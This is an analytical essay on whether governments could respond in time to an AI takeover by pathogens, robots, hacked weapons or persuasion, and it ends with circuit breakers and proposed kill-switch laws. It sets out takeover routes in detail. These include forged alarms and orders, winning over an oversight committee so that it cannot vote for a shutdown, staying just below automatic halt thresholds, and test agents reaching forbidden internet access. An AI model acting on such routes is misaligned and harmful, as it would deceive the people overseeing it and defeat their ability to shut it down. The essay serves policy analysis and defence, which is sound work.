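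An AI system choosing a pathogen could avoid any that already have a candidate vaccine. Suppose infections double every four days, as they did in England in March 2020, and nothing slows them.

| Infections when somebody notices | Days until infections equal the world's population |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92 |
| 100,000 | 65 |
| 1 million | 52 |

Even a vaccine that met the 100-day target would arrive too late in every row, and manufacturers would then have to make billions of doses. These figures are a worst case, because real epidemics slow as they run out of people to infect and as frightened people stay at home. But an attacker could start with many infections by releasing the pathogen in several cities.

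Slowing the spread would help more than speeding up the vaccine. If precautions lengthened the doubling time from four days to 16, an outbreak noticed at 1,000 infections would take about a year to reach everyone. A vaccine developed as slowly as the COVID-19 one would be approved before then, though most people would still be waiting for a dose. Countries that reacted as Taiwan did in 2020, taking modest precautions before anyone was sure of the threat, would have the best chance of surviving until the vaccine reached them.

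### Robots and drones

A robotic army would take much longer to prepare than a pathogen takes to spread, because somebody has to manufacture it. Ford began building a bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in 1941 and took about three years to reach a rate of one bomber an hour. Production of simpler weapons can grow faster. Ukrainian officials say that, under the pressure of war, the country went from making a few thousand drones in 2022 to about two million in 2024.

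Superintelligent managers might beat both records. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a robot economy that on its own would double in size about once a year. They point out that a modern car factory already produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. With a one-year doubling time, a robot force would grow by about 6 per cent during a month's delay, whereas an epidemic whose infections doubled every four days would grow almost two-hundredfold. A government that wanted to stop the robots would have time to pass a law, though perhaps not if it took as long as the EU did over its AI Act. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that doubling times could eventually shrink to weeks, which would remove most of that time.

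New factories, power lines and mines are also hard to hide. Officials would know that the robots existed, but they would probably see them as an economic success or a necessary defence. They would therefore be slow to recognise the danger, much as Whitty and his colleagues knew about the coronavirus for weeks before they understood how far it had spread.

Once the robots existed, an attack could be quick. Forethought explained why in its 2025 work on AI-enabled coups. If AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who could refuse to take part, a leader who controls those systems no longer needs anyone's consent. Forethought is mainly concerned with people using AI this way, but the same would apply to an AI system that gave the orders itself.

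An attacker might not have to build the machines. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts an argument from Forethought that once military systems that run without human operators were widespread, a skilled hacker might compromise many of them at once, disabling some and seizing others. During a constitutional crisis, that could be enough to bring down a democracy. The post connects the argument to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models that completed AISI's simulated attacks.

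An AI that hacked existing weapons would avoid years of construction. At the fastest, this might take the hours or days that models tested by AISI needed to take over a small network with no security team. Military networks should be much harder to take over, and nobody has published a comparable test on one. Most military drones also still have human operators, so this danger depends on whether armed forces decide to remove them.

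Soldiers who refused orders helped to defeat the coups in Moscow, Ankara and Seoul, but hacked machines would not refuse. Loyal troops would have to destroy them, jam their communications or cut off their supplies. Cutting off supplies may be easiest, because a small battery-powered drone flies for less than an hour before it needs recharging, and larger weapons need fuel, ammunition and repairs. People do most of that work today. A hacked drone force might therefore be unable to hold a country for a week, even if it could kill the government's leaders in an afternoon.

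Conquering one country would also leave the others free to act. Denmark surrendered within hours of the German invasion in April 1940, but Germany lost control of the country five years later because it had been defeated elsewhere. To make a takeover irreversible, a robot force would therefore have to defeat or deter every major army, which would take longer than seizing a capital unless the robots belonged to all of those armies.

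### Weapons that already exist

An AI system that used an existing arsenal would not have to manufacture weapons, but it would have to break into the command network or deceive the people who operate it. The preparation time is unknown because governments keep nuclear command systems separate from the public internet and do not publish tests of them. Officials might notice nothing until the weapons were in use. A missile between Russia and the United States takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so nearly all of the useful response time comes before launch.

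Deceiving people on alert may be easier than hacking, since they have only minutes to judge what they see. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. An AI system could forge an alarm that looked like the attack officers expected.

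A nuclear attack would be the fastest route to disaster, but it would be a poor way to gain power. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND summarises a 2025 study he led on whether AI could cause human extinction. His team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all 12,000-plus of the world's nuclear warheads. The explosions and fallout could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's farmland. Such a war would also wreck power stations and chip factories that the AI needed.

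Threatening to launch would make more sense, but the AI would have to reveal itself to make the threat. Crews could then start disabling warheads and missiles by hand, though the AI might fire while they worked. Nobody can estimate how long such a standoff would last. The AI might do better to stay hidden and trick two countries into fighting each other, since that would weaken both without anyone looking for a third party.

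### Two fictional timelines

Two published scenarios describe a takeover that ends with weapons. Both are fiction, so their dates are not evidence of how quickly anything would happen. But their explicit assumptions let a reader look for the moment when a government could have acted.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* after about 25 tabletop exercises and with comments from more than 100 people. In its "race" ending, the leading AI company keeps going because a Chinese competitor is close behind. They presented it as their best guess. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, describes his "worst nightmare" in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), but he does not expect AI to progress as fast as it does in his story.

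| Stage | *AI 2027*, race ending | Clymer's story |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | October 2027, a leaked memo says that the AI may be misaligned | Late 2025, a whistleblower says that the AI is uncontrollable |
| Official decision | October 2027, a committee votes to keep using the AI | Early 2026, officials dismiss warnings |
| Humans lose their last real chance | About December 2027 | About March 2026 |
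| Military step | 2028, AI enters the armed forces and factories reach a million robots a month | July 2026, a forged order starts a war between the US and China |
| Pathogens released | Mid-2030 | Two weeks after the war begins |
| Result | Most people die within hours | 3 per cent of people are alive in January 2027 |

In *AI 2027*, the government acts fairly quickly but fails to authorise a pause. Within weeks of the leak, the White House expands an existing contract with the company and sets up a joint oversight committee. Researchers brief the committee on signs that the AI is deceiving its developers, including probes of its internal workings that suggest it often thinks about takeover. The committee votes 6–4 to continue, because each piece of evidence could have an innocent explanation and the competitor is only two months behind. The AI then helps design its successor, which by December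 is advising members of Congress and military leaders.

Governments in this story have about two months between the leaked warning and the point of no return. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought AI could plausibly improve up to five times faster or slower during 2027 than they describe. Applying the same factor to those two months gives a range from 12 days to ten months. A government could pass an emergency law in ten months, but would barely have time to set up a committee in 12 days.

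The AI then waits two and a half years before it kills anyone. It already controls the robot economy and has the trust of governments, so it gains by delaying until success is almost certain. The takeover takes about two months, counted from the leak, and is over long before the killing. Counting from the release of the pathogens would make it seem to take only hours.

In Clymer's story, governments fail to recognise the danger. Rival AI systems, some of them loyal to their developers, report that the leading model is misaligned. Officials discount these reports because the rival companies would gain if the leading company slowed down. Their suspicion is reasonable, and a real government would find it hard to tell a genuine warning from a commercial attack.

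By March 2026 the AI has taken control of its developer's data centres. It estimates that people would need nearly six months to clean them, while it needs only about four to develop its pathogens. Even if the company had discovered the intrusion at once, cleaning would have finished too late, so the company would have had to switch everything off. The AI also uses faked intelligence to convince the United States that China is about to invade Taiwan, and China that the United States is planning a pre-emptive strike on its AI supply chains.

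In this scenario, the war starts when the AI imitates a commander's voice and orders a naval officer to strike. The officer verifies the order quickly because the authentication codes match. The president does not know whether the strike was a mistake, but he persuades Congress to authorise force rather than admit that. The political embarrassment of admitting it makes the order hard to reverse.

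After the pathogens appear, the governments in the story act fairly fast. The US and China agree on an emergency treaty and most countries impose lockdowns, but these measures fail because the pathogens also travel through air and water. By this point the problem is execution, since no available measure works. Clymer's dates conflict, because he places the release in June 2026, a month before the war that comes first in the story.

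His story depends on several people missing or ignoring what they see. Laboratory staff who believe they are developing a medicine find a test animal dead and covered in strange fuzz, but nobody reports it. The AI also builds bases on every major continent, and no intelligence agency finds them until after the release. A real AI system running many laboratories would risk the kind of tip-off that exposed the Turkish plot.

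### Would defences improve as well?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that in *AI 2027* only the attacker improves. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), an essay on his website, he notes that AI in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by about 2029, yet people in 2030 have hardly any new protection against disease. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by then, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

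He estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, instant testing by three and stronger immune defences by 1.5, which multiply to 18. He puts the combined reduction at 10 to 20 times and says that even measles could no longer spread. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or below, but a tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would keep spreading. His claim therefore holds only towards the top of his range. A tenfold reduction would still stop most other diseases and slow the rest, giving vaccine makers more time.

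Buterin also proposes monitoring the environment for unfamiliar viruses by reading their genes. This would shorten the detection lag, which matters because the attack in *AI 2027* depends on infecting almost everyone before anyone notices. He accepts that a war fought with AI-designed pathogens would still be extremely dangerous, and that his arguments do not cover very small drones or every kind of engineered organism. But he thinks an AI already in a strong position might not attack if it expected even partial failure.

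Much of this would work only if the defenders had superintelligent AI, and in *AI 2027* the best American and Chinese systems have secretly made a deal. An AI system planning an attack could fail to invent the crucial filter or supply one with a hidden flaw. Buterin partly anticipates this problem, saying that his defences require local authorities that the leading AI does not control, security systems that it cannot hack all at once, and people who have not been talked out of defending themselves. He also concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else.

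The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many independent AI systems of similar strength there would be. Buterin also expects AI to develop more slowly than *AI 2027* does, and he admits that governments could not realistically deploy many of these measures on a short timeline. Filters and sensors would help only if they were installed before the attack, whereas vaccine development can begin afterwards.

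The RAND team asked the narrower question of whether an AI that wanted to kill every human could do it. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but found that killing everyone would be very hard, not impossible. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to hunt down communities that isolated themselves. The team also thought that an AI could make the Earth uninhabitable by producing hundreds of millions of tonnes of powerful greenhouse gases without international monitors noticing.

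According to Scientific American, the AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on the subject, argues that the RAND team's obstacles to extinction matter less after a takeover. An AI that already governed people could order some of them to kill others, as human rulers have done in past genocides. It could also act slowly, because people who had permanently lost control could not use the extra time. Survivors on remote islands would be an obstacle to extinction but not to a takeover, which could be complete while nearly everyone was still alive.

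An AI would also have to keep running without people, which would slow a takeover. If it released a deadly pathogen today, it would soon lose the workers who run power stations, repair data centres and make chips. Clymer's AI solves this by protecting a small group of human recruits who build its first factories, and robots do not outnumber them until 2031. A reader commenting below the story doubts that 3 per cent of the population could keep enough industry going, and this assumption is one of the story's weaker points. The AI in *AI 2027* waits until it has the robots it needs.

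An AI that needed a robot workforce before it could safely attack would need years to acquire one. Armed forces and regulators could see this happening and limit how many factories, weapons and power stations AI systems could run. But they would have to act while the robots were still useful and apparently obedient, and while other countries were building their own.

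## Would a persuasion-led takeover outrun the response?

Governments could limit how many factories and weapons AI systems run, but only if officials wanted to. In a persuasion-led takeover, the AI system would try to influence what those officials want. The TakeOverBench web page *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes an AI that uses communication, social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) and long-term planning. The page gives no estimate of how long this would take.

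### Why this looks like the slowest route

Infiltrating a government has usually taken people years. Günter Guillaume, an East German spy, moved to West Germany in 1956 and took 16 years to become a personal aide to the chancellor, Willy Brandt. Soldiers and civil servants take decades to reach posts where one person's decision matters, and most countries elect a government only every four or five years.

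A ministry might give an AI assistant access to its papers within months, and the same assistant could serve every minister at once. An AI system could also reach voters much faster than human canvassers can. Romanians cast about nine million ballots in the first round of their 2024 presidential election. A 14-minute conversation with each voter would take 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 canvassers. An AI system with enough computing power could hold all these conversations in one evening, if all nine million voters were willing to talk to it.

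After winning people's support, an AI would have to keep it, which may take longer. In theory, governments would therefore have months or years to respond, while Congress passed most of its emergency laws within weeks.

### Why slowness may not help

The extra time helps only if someone notices the campaign. A worm crashes computers and an epidemic fills hospitals, but each step of a persuasion campaign could be legal and ordinary. For example, an official might follow an AI assistant's good advice, then check its advice less carefully the next time. This resembles the gradual loss of control through dependence, except that the AI system would be directing it.

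In a persuasion-led takeover, the AI system would persuade the same people who had to respond to it. Suppose a committee of nine needs five votes to shut down an AI system. Members whom the system has won over always vote against the shutdown, and each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of voting for it when the evidence is good.

| Members won over | Chance that the committee votes for a shutdown |
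|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 per cent |
| 2 | 97 per cent |
| 3 | 89 per cent |
| 4 | 59 per cent |
| 5 | 0 |

Winning over the first two committee members hardly matters, but winning over the fifth makes a shutdown impossible. Nobody would see anything happen that day. Real members also influence each other, so the committee could turn earlier or later than the table suggests.

In a persuasion-led takeover, the recognition and authorisation lags would grow along with the threat, because fewer and fewer officials would agree that there was a problem. A government that waited for better evidence might find it harder to act once it had the evidence. In an epidemic, by contrast, a government's response time stays roughly the same while the threat grows.

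Trust can slow a response even when nobody has changed their mind. In May 1973, security officials told West German Chancellor Willy Brandt that they suspected his aide Günter Guillaume of spying. They advised Brandt to keep him in place while they gathered proof, and police arrested Guillaume 11 months later.

### How long governments took to answer covert influence

Russia ran two operations around the 2016 US election. From 2014 the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid staff to pose as Americans on social media. From March 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from Democratic Party organisations and staff, then published them.

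The American journalist Adrian Chen described the company's hoaxes in June 2015. The first official warning came on 7 October 2016, 32 days before the vote. The US Department of Homeland Security and the office that oversees US intelligence agencies said they were confident that the Russian government had directed the email thefts to interfere with the election (DHS and ODNI, 2016). Their statement did not mention the fake accounts. The same afternoon, a recording of Donald Trump boasting about groping women emerged and pushed the warning out of the headlines.

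The *Joint DHS, ODNI, FBI Statement on Russian Malicious Cyber Activity* (2016) repeated the accusation on 29 December, and President Obama expelled 35 Russian officials that day. The agencies publicly described the fake accounts in January 2017, two months after Trump won. Prosecutors charged 13 Russians linked to the company in February 2018 and 12 intelligence officers that July, but none has stood trial.

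A Senate committee later concluded that the Obama administration had hesitated partly because a warning might look partisan and weaken confidence in the election. Officials responding to an AI system that favoured one party would face the same difficulty.

Romania acted much faster. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian candidate with about 5 per cent in the polls, won the first round of the presidential election. He had not taken part in any televised debates but had received millions of views on TikTok in the last days of the campaign.

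Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) describes what happened next. The national defence council discussed possible foreign interference that week and kept its findings secret. The Constitutional Court did not ask for them, and on 2 December it confirmed the result after a recount. President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence on 4 December. The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had boosted Georgescu, according to RFE/RL, and a campaign that a "state actor" had probably organised. On the evening of 5 December the court said it would consider complaints only after the runoff on 8 December. The next day it annulled the whole election, although Romanians abroad had already begun to vote.

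The table gives the four delays. It counts the Romanian campaign from mid-November, when the intelligence records say the accounts became very active.

| Delay | Stolen emails, United States | Fake accounts, United States | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | About 6 weeks, until party staff noticed intruders | About 14 months, to Chen's article | About 2 weeks, to the surprise result |
| Recognition | More than 5 months, to the October warning | 19 months, to the agencies' January report | 10 days, to the declassified records |
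| Authorisation | 83 days, to the expulsions | 13 months, to the criminal charges | 2 days, to the ruling |
| Execution | Too late for the vote | Too late for the vote | Hours to stop the runoff, 5 months to elect a president |

Romania had an obvious warning, when a candidate whom pollsters had dismissed came first, and a deadline, because the runoff was two weeks away. An AI system that won over officials one at a time would create neither, so the American fake accounts are the closer precedent. Officials took 33 months to describe those accounts in public, even though a journalist had done so about halfway through that period.

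### Was Romania right to cancel the vote?

The court based its ruling on three breaches, not on Russian interference. ADZ's *Basis der Wahlannullierung vor Journalisten erklärt* lists them as opaque campaign financing, undisclosed political advertising and misuse of social media. Georgescu had reported spending nothing on his campaign. Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun in May 2025, pointed out this distinction at a press conference in November 2026, according to *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (Nitu, 2026). But he added that Russia had tried to influence the vote, according to Fakti's *Dan*.

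*Romania* (2024), from the Polish research institute OSW, calls the evidence vague and the procedure doubtful. It also quotes Elena Lasconi, the pro-European candidate who would have faced Georgescu in the runoff, accusing the court of "trampling on democracy". Within a month, Euronews (2024) covered an investigation by the Romanian outlet Snoop, which suggested that a centre-right party had paid for a TikTok campaign with about 130 influencers that ended up helping Georgescu. In 2025, VSquare reported that nobody had yet proved the Russian influence that the secret service had alleged.

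Others think the Russian role is clear. In *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, another Polish institute, PISM, treated the case as proof that Russia can interfere in Western elections. In September 2025 the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said that Russia had waged a large-scale hybrid campaign (Romania Insider, *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says*, 2025). Prosecutors also sent Georgescu to trial on charges of complicity in an attempted coup (Marica, *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial*). Dan has promised a public report on the Russian campaign, but on 3 December 2026, almost two years after the ruling, he said only that it would appear "within a reasonable timeframe" (Dumitrescu, *Romanian former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu had connections with Russia, president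 says*).

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) that a court can annul an election without proving that breaches changed the result. The court must still rely on clearly established facts and show convincingly that the result could have been different. If it acts on its own initiative, as Romania's Constitutional Court did, it must also explain its evidence. The Romanian court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, has cited the commission's support, according to Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026), but the commission expressly declined to judge the Romanian case.

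*The Romanian 2024 Election Annulment*, from the election advisory organisation IFES, identifies the annulment's main weakness as the court's heavy reliance on intelligence reports that candidates and voters could not check or contest. The evidence of hidden financing is fairly strong, since large online campaigns cost money. Evidence that Russia ran the campaign has taken much longer to emerge, and nobody has measured how many votes the campaign moved.

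The court needed a breach of the rules to act. The Venice Commission finds it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulment, because campaigns exist to convince people. An AI system that persuaded voters openly and within the spending rules would therefore give a court few grounds to annul the result. The ruling also didn't change voters' opinions. The authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, but another nationalist, George Simion, won 46.4 per cent in the second round.

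Anyone who tries to stop a persuasion-led takeover has to overrule what people say they want. That makes a mistaken response much more harmful than, say, disconnecting a healthy server, and it gives governments an excuse to cancel elections they are losing. Courts have good reasons to move slowly, and an AI system could take advantage of that caution.

### How well AI systems persuade

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI and the University of Oxford. The paper covers four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion.

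In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human. The researchers randomly assigned each participant's conversation partner without saying which kind it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

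The researchers tried to make the human side strong. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Top performers could earn up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
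| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's average effect was about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. No human persuader reliably did better than the AI.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. Officials who rely on an AI system's briefings might therefore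 feel better informed while being misled.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and people who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

### From changing an answer to winning allegiance

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation.

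If the AI's effect faded at a constant rate, it halved about every three and a half months. An AI system that talked to the same people every few weeks might renew the effect faster than it faded, but nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters in which they had little at stake. Someone who had promised to support an AI system would have to keep that promise when colleagues objected, journalists asked questions, or the police arrived.

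Reaching people is another obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is, and few people outside a paid study will argue about politics with a chatbot for 14 minutes. Officials who use an assistant every day are easier to reach and may come to trust it as they would a colleague, though the study did not test that kind of relationship. A takeover would also need to persuade far fewer officials than voters. In *AI 2027*, the oversight committee voted 6–4 to keep using the AI, so two changed votes could have reversed the decision. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could try to persuade the people auditing it.

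A temporary change of mind can be enough if it leads to a permanent decision. A voter has to support a candidate only on polling day, and a minister has to trust an AI system only until the contract giving it control of a network takes effect.

### What might expose it

Open societies make long deceptions difficult. Chen described the Russian fake accounts well before any US agency publicly did, and Romanian journalists found the party-funded TikTok campaign within a month. Opposition parties gain by exposing a government that has come under outside influence, and courts can force people to hand over documents. To take over by persuasion, an AI system would have to prevent journalists, opposition parties and courts from stopping it over a period of years, whereas a worm has to evade defenders for only hours.

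Large conspiracies also tend to leak. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes used plots that had come to light to estimate the risk of exposure. On assumptions generous to the plotters, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with roughly a 5 per cent chance of exposure. At the same rate per person, the chance for a dozen people would be about 0.02 per cent. Real plotters probably do worse, as the major who exposed the Turkish coup suggests, but small groups still have the advantage.

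This protection depends on members knowing that they belong to a plot. An official who believed that an AI system gave the best advice would have no secret to reveal, and might defend the system in public. There might be no human who knew the system's plan.

An AI system's conversations usually leave written records on its developer's computers, and investigators could search them for signs that it was telling different officials conflicting stories. But they would first need a reason to look, and would then have to find a pattern among millions of ordinary exchanges. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble for weeks before the July attack without understanding them.

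Rival parties that use competing assistants might expose each other's errors, but they might not if both relied on the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A misaligned model that served both sides could do this without its developer's knowledge.

### Slow persuasion, sudden act

A persuasion-led takeover would probably be most dangerous if combined with a faster route. For example, an AI system could spend two years earning a defence ministry's trust and then seize its networks in a night.

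Persuasion would mainly lengthen the authorisation lag. Once the system acted openly, many people outside the circle it had won over could quickly see that something was wrong. But the order to disconnect it might have to come from a minister who had relied on it for two years and wanted to hear its explanation first. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's undefended test network. If a real attack took that long, the system might only need to make one person hesitate overnight. At the Capitol in 2021, authorisation took more than three hours even though nobody had spent years persuading officials to doubt the alarm.

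People can sometimes act without waiting for an order, as Boston's air traffic controllers did on 11 September 2001 when they phoned the military directly. Soldiers can refuse commands, and technicians can pull out cables. To be safe, the AI system would have to win over everyone who could stop it single-handedly, or keep them from learning what was happening. Each additional person it approached might become suspicious and report it.

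## Can decisions be made faster by preparing them in advance?

Governments can reduce approval delays through pre-authorisation, which means deciding before a crisis to permit or require an action when a stated trigger is met. The American nuclear launch procedure works this way, although a person still has to give the order. A circuit breaker goes further and halts a system automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. An AI system that had won over a minister could delay a shutdown only if the shutdown needed that minister's approval.

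### Systems that stop themselves

During the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, futures on the S&P 500 share index fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. The rules then in force would have halted the whole stock market only after it fell 10 per cent in a day, and the fall stopped just short of that. But the Chicago exchange that trades the futures had its own automatic pause, which stopped trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover when trading resumed. Regulators later lowered the threshold for the whole market.

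Nuclear reactors and power grids have similar devices. In the most common type of reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. If pressure, temperature or the rate of the nuclear reaction passes a limit, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods fall in and stop the reaction. On a grid, relays measure frequency and current, and disconnect lines, generators or whole districts before a fault can spread.

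| System | Trigger | Speed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock market | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous close | Immediate, for 15 minutes or the rest of the day | Four halts in March 2020, all during real falls, but nearly 1,300 halts of individual shares and funds on one day in August 2015 |
| Nuclear reactor | Readings pass a safety limit | A few seconds | Several unplanned shutdowns a year per US reactor in the early 1980s, fewer than one now |
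| Power grid | Frequency drops too far, or the current looks like a short circuit | A fraction of a second | Roughly 7 per cent of protection actions in North America are errors, mostly needless disconnections |

Reactor operators reduced their false alarms partly by fixing the pumps and instruments that caused them. Protection systems also usually act only when at least two of several independent sensors agree, so one broken sensor cannot shut down a reactor.

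Grid relays have sometimes made a failure worse. On 14 August 2003 a relay in Ohio disconnected a heavily loaded power line as if it had a short circuit. The power shifted to other lines, whose relays disconnected them too, and within about seven minutes some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost electricity.

People still have work to do after an automatic halt. The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut itself down within seconds of a fault on 28 March 1979. Its operators then misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted.

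A halt can hasten the event it is meant to prevent if people see it coming. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed them twice in the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. Regulators withdrew it that night. An AI system that knew a circuit breaker's threshold could stay just below it, or do everything it needed to do before the halt.

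These devices work best where engineers know which measurement signals danger and where stopping is usually safer than continuing. Nobody has a measurement for misalignment comparable to pressure or frequency. The closest substitutes are events, such as a test agent reaching the open internet or a copy of a model leaving its developer's computers. OpenAI's new rule works like a circuit breaker but relies on people to act. Under it, staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

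### Getting the first report sooner

Where no breaker exists, officials have to hear about a danger before they can use their powers against it. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Ortega, of the safety research organisation Apollo Research, proposes a 24-hour limit for reporting, modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

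Under his plan, before releasing a model, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not threaten national security. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim counts as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. The developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency can then coordinate an emergency response.

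Legislators have proposed longer limits. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Lieu and Moran that would let the government order a shutdown, allows 15 days. California law also allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. State advisers want to reduce the 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which outside evaluators would report an imminent risk within 72 hours (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*).

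Within a 15-day reporting limit, GPT-6.2 Astra could repeat its median attack on AISI's undefended test network 23 times. The limit would also have been too long for the July attack. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert about the hacking test on 27 June, so a report due 15 days later would have arrived on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. A report within 24 hours would have arrived 13 days before they got in.

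But a shorter deadline would probably have made no difference on its own. OpenAI's staff decided on 27 June that the test need not stop, so they would not have thought they had an incident to report. Ortega's definition would help more than his deadline, because staff would only have to check an event against a written claim. If OpenAI had claimed in writing that its test agents could not reach the internet, the forbidden access that its staff noticed around 26 May would have counted as an incident immediately. However, Ortega's plan covers only models already available to the public, so he would have to extend it to internal tests.

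A broad definition with a short deadline would also produce many reports of trivial events, and someone would have to read them. Services Australia left OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in unread for almost 36 hours, longer than Ortega would give a developer to send such a report. A duty officer who could call engineers at night might save as much time as the deadline. Companies reasonably want time to establish the facts, but they could send a short warning within a day and a full report later, as the EU's NIS2 directive already requires for cyberattacks.

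### The power to order a halt

Once officials know of a danger, they need the authority to act. The American government can stretch some of its existing powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month.

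That was fast, but export law is poorly suited to stopping a misaligned system because it restricts who may use a model, not whether the model runs. Several proposals would create a power better suited to this.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a system after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and a court could review the order later. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day. The government would depend on the company to carry out the order because it would have no switch of its own, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

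The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on oversight of advanced AI, would give the commerce secretary a similar power, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 19 November 2026, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would include emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a compliance website.

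California's proposal came from a report that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November. State officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar requirement, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

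| Proposal | Trigger | Who could order a halt | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of homeland security | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Introduced, with changes under discussion |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Federal government | Outline only |
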